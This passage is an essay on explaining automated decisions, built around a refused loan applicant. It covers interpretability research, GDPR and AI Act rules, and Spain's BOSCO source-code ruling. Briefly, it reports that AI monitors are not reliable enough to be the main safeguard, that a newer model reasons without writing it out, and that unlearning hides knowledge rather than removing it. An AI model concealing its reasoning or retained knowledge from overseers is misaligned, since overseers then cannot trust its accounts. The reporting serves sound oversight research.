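Knowing what most neurons do isn't enough to know why a network refused Marta, because so many of them act together. Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although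 the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's internal activity into words. A second model is given a snapshot of that activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. A third model tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry some information about the original numbers.

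This is close to the interpreting program that Sangüesa considered, and it has the problem he foresaw. The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description could help the third model rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their findings with other methods.

The descriptions sometimes reveal personal traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the context. This would matter to Marta if a bank used a language model to read applications, because the model might still infer her gender even if the form didn't ask for it. A model can represent a fact without using it in a decision, so to find out whether gender affected the decision, researchers would have to change the internal activity that represents gender and see whether the answer changed.

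The bank can't rely on the model's own account either. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may reveal less. Training a model to forget something wouldn't be enough either. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They tested knowledge about cyberattacks, but a bank that claimed its model had forgotten postcodes would need to rule out the same problem.

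These results are for language models and may not carry over to a network that scores tables of figures. For an ordinary loan, the bank may have a simpler option. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (de Laat, 2018) recommends models that people can interpret, either by design or through explanations added afterwards. If a readable points rule predicts repayment about as well as a neural network, the bank has little excuse for using the network.

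### Who should hold the debate

Sangüesa ends by calling for an informed, wide-ranging public debate that includes all affected groups. He does not say who should hold it or who would have to act on the result. *Transparent to whom*, an article from the same year, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, which makes this gap more serious. Publishing a loan program's code achieves little if no one has the skill, time and motive to examine it.

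De Laat would give full transparency only to oversight bodies. He thinks that opening algorithms to the public could make companies lose their competitive edge and would add little accountability, because sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque anyway. An oversight body has advantages over Marta because it can employ specialists and compare her file with thousands of others without publishing anyone's data. But it also needs a standard to check against. If the officials alone decide whether postcodes or part-time work may count, the people who bear the consequences have no part in the justification.

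Sangüesa says that such a debate still has to overcome problems of comprehension, translation and communication. It might never start if everyone first had to understand neural networks. But, like the housing applicants, people can discuss whether a bank should use postcodes without knowing how its program works. A parliament or regulator could hold hearings with borrowers and refused applicants, set a rule, and have auditors test whether banks obey it. The auditors would need the skills Sangüesa describes, but Marta could take part from the beginning without them.

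## Citizens' rights over data and algorithms in European and Spanish law

In 2018, Sangüesa called European data protection law a tentative first step. The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had then applied only since May of that year. Since then, the EU's highest court has ruled on what the GDPR requires companies to explain, and the EU has passed an AI Act. Spain's Supreme Court has ordered the government to hand over the code of a program used to decide who gets a discount on electricity. Sangüesa is not known to have commented, in English, Spanish or Catalan, on the AI Act or on the public bodies that supervise algorithms.

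### Control over one's own data

Sangüesa also founded MyData Hub, according to an author's note on the Catalan page for his and Guersenzvaig's design essay, *La intel·ligència artificial com a material de disseny*. The hub is the Barcelona group within mydata.org, a network that promotes people's sovereignty over their personal data.

The MyData movement argued in its 2017 declaration that people have had data protection rights for decades but find them hard to use. It wants people to be able to see who holds data about them, move that data between services, and give or withdraw permission without working through separate terms for each company.

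Marta, the applicant in the loan example, could then send the bank her income record directly and withdraw access once the bank had decided. The GDPR gives her part of this control by letting her see and correct the data a company holds on her, and take with her the data she supplied under a contract or by consent. But full control over her file would still not let her see the bank's lending rule, because the rule is not data about her.

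### What the GDPR requires a company to explain

The GDPR lets an organisation make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human review it. The organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

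The EU Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, cited trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it worked.

The court held that the woman was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues had recommended.

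This brings the law closer to Sangüesa's position, because a bank can't satisfy it by sending Marta code she can't read. Mentioning only her income would probably not be enough either if her postcode had also counted against her, because that would omit a principle the bank actually applied.

Marta may have no way of knowing that something is missing. The judgment helps somewhat, because a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The court ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance, as Austrian law had done by normally denying access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

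The bank might also argue that the special rules don't apply because an employee made the final decision. The same court had limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The rules may still not apply if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence.

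### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers part of this gap. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits, even when a person makes the final choice. People who are seriously affected by such a decision and believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it adds to the GDPR.

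Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could cause, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

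The AI Act does not require organisations to consult the people affected by their AI systems. Its preamble says they could involve representatives of those affected, independent experts and civil-society organisations where appropriate, but the preamble is not binding. A council could therefore comply with the Act and still consult residents too late. The GDPR is slightly firmer, because an organisation that must assess a risky use of personal data has to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", though it decides when that is.

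The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them, including the impact assessment, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which does not apply until December 2027, so a refused applicant probably can't use it before then.

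The Act also has a gap in its coverage of older kinds of software. It covers systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Such a program can still decide whether someone receives a benefit, and the best-known Spanish dispute about an algorithm seems to involve a program of this kind.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

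The Spanish government gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, known as the *bono social*. Since late 2017, a program called BOSCO has checked who qualifies. The Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) judgment *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), which decided a case about BOSCO, describes how the program works. People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details and those of other household members into BOSCO. The program checks them against the legal requirements and shows a green or red flag. The company must follow the result. It doesn't see the underlying personal data, which protects applicants' privacy, but it also doesn't see why BOSCO refused someone. The program gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check.

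Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, had received reports that the BOSCO program wrongly turned people down. It asked for the source code to confirm the reports and look for other faults, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026). In court, Civio pointed out that BOSCO had refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it and had demanded from large families a form of consent that the rules did not require.

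The ministry would not release the code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council, which hears complaints about refused requests for information, ordered the ministry to release the technical specification, the test results and other documents, but not the code. Civio lost in a lower court in December 2021 and again on appeal in April 2024. It then asked the Supreme Court whether the government could use intellectual property as "an excuse" to hide how such programs work, in the words of Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025).

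Civio won on 11 September 2025, almost seven years after its complaint to the council. The Tribunal Supremo held that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. When a public body uses a program to grant or refuse social rights, the right to information sometimes requires access to the source code, so that people can check whether the program follows the law. The court decided that a description of BOSCO's functions was not enough and ordered the state to give Civio the code.

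A specification describes what the programmers were supposed to build, which may differ from the code they wrote. Suppose a rule gives a discount to households with an income of up to €15,000, but a programmer types "less than" instead of "up to". BOSCO would refuse everyone who earned exactly €15,000, even though the specification looked correct. The court noted that automation multiplies such an error because the program repeats it in every similar case.

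BOSCO is easier to review than most of the systems that worried Sangüesa, because its code is meant to implement published legal rules that reviewers can check it against. The court said that the reasons for an automated administrative decision lie in the parameters set in the code. For a program of this kind, explaining the decision also provides much of its legal justification. A neural network trained on past cases contains no list of legal conditions for a reviewer to check. Even with BOSCO, reviewers can't tell from the code whether the law set a fair income limit or whether the tax agency supplied a wrong figure.

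The judgment also changes little for the individual applicant. Civio gets the code, but an applicant who sees a red flag still gets no reason. The GDPR may help applicants more. The court cited a November 2024 decision by Spain's data protection agency, which had classified BOSCO's checks as automated decisions under the GDPR. Applicants should therefore be able to ask for the kind of explanation that the EU court described a few months after that decision. Access to the code can still help people who never ask for an explanation. If a fault affected 5,000 widows, perhaps a few dozen would ask for one, while one reviewer with the code could find the fault and have it corrected for all of them.

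Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* presents the ruling as a precedent for access to other public systems. Its timeline of the case ends with the judgment and does not mention the code being handed over. In February 2026, FSFE also welcomed the ruling as support for people's freedom to study the software that governments use.

### Security and ownership

The government argued mainly that releasing the code would create a security risk. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) summarises the official report that persuaded the appeal court. The report warned that anyone who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency, or even reach tax agency data. An attacker might find a previously unknown flaw, and the ministry's staff would have no patch for it and might not notice the attack. The data at risk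 included income, disability and whether someone had suffered gender-based violence.

The Supreme Court could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried risks, because its review was limited to questions of law, but it decided that the lower courts had drawn the wrong conclusion from that finding. The government's own security experts had said that revealing source code makes weaknesses more serious in any application. If that were enough for a refusal, the court reasoned, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. The lower courts should have weighed the risk in this case against the public interest in checking BOSCO.

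The judges added that openness can improve security. Officials have a reason to write safer code when others will read it, and outside reviewers may find flaws early. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite its sensitive purpose. The judges pointed out that the code Civio wanted contained no applicants' personal data.

These replies are convincing for BOSCO because the conditions for the discount are already public law, so an applicant would learn little about how to cheat from reading the code. They would be weaker for some other programs, such as one that selects tax returns for inspection, because publishing its exact thresholds would help people stay just below them. De Laat's proposal to give full access only to oversight bodies suits that case better than general publication.

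The court agreed with the government that copyright protected BOSCO, and Civio had accepted this by the hearing. But the court reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward authors and let them recover their investment. These aims mattered less for a program that the state had created because the law required it, and that did not compete in a market. The court also suggested precautions, such as a confidentiality agreement or a ban on using the code for other purposes.

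That reasoning will be harder to apply when a public body buys its software. A company that sells the same program to 50 councils could lose income if one council released the code. Councils can reduce the problem by writing a right of inspection into the purchase contract. The Spanish transparency law that Civio used is less help with Marta's bank, because it gives access to information held by public bodies. For private firms, the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet case is more useful, because it lets an authority examine a trade secret without making it public.

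### What civil-society groups asked for

The timeline of Civio's campaign also includes a 2022 letter to the government about the future oversight of algorithms and AI, when Spain was preparing a national agency for that purpose, AESIA. In 2023 IA Ciudadana, a coalition of Spanish civil-society groups, addressed the AI Act while EU institutions were still negotiating it. The groups wanted more openness about the systems in use and a say for the people those systems affect.

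They obtained more on openness than on participation. The government approved AESIA's statute in August 2023. The final AI Act includes the right to an explanation and the impact assessment, and it requires most public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 would have required organisations other than small and medium-sized firms to involve representatives of the affected groups in the assessment as far as possible. The final Act includes this only as the suggestion in the preamble.

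The new agency, AESIA, has not closed the gap in supervision that the BOSCO case exposed. In September 2025, two years after the government approved AESIA's statute, the Supreme Court gave Civio BOSCO's code, partly because, it noted, Spain had no independent supervisory authority to ensure that such applications worked correctly. AESIA supervises AI, so programs that only apply written rules may remain outside its authority.

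Spain's 2022 equality law covers algorithms more broadly. It directs public administrations to promote impact assessments and to give priority to transparency in algorithms used for decisions. But its main provision applies only where "technically feasible", and wording such as "promote" leaves an applicant who is refused with little to enforce.

### Cost and delay

Companies and public bodies also object to the work that wider disclosure and consultation require. Staff have to prepare documents, answer questions and organise meetings, and a small council may have nobody with the skills to do this. Delay can hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. If a council spends six months consulting on a program that would process benefit claims faster, claimants wait six months longer for the improvement.

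Eguiluz, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, reject the common belief that regulation and innovation are opposed. They point out that AI now operates in critical infrastructure and decision-making, where failures cause social, economic and democratic harm. Two of the four co-authors work for companies in the Adevinta classified-advertising group, so the argument doesn't come only from campaigners or academics. But it is a position paper, and a general case for regulation can't show that any particular consultation is worthwhile.

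The price of consultation per case depends on how many cases a program handles. A €40,000 consultation adds 40 cents per case if the program will handle 100,000 applications, but €400 if it will handle 100. It makes sense to require consultation for large systems that decide on benefits or credit, and to accept a simpler check for small ones. Councils that use the same program could also share one assessment.

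Secrecy also costs money. The dispute over BOSCO went through the transparency council and three courts, and the government had to pay lawyers and technical experts to defend its refusal. The appeal court ordered Civio to pay legal costs, though the Supreme Court later reversed that order. Few refused applicants could risk having to pay such costs to get a discount on their electricity bill.

Consultation before launch can be quick if the organisers choose participants with different circumstances. BOSCO's designers could have asked some widows and large families to try the program with their real documents. A citizen laboratory could host such a session, and a few days of testing might have revealed both errors that Civio later took to court.
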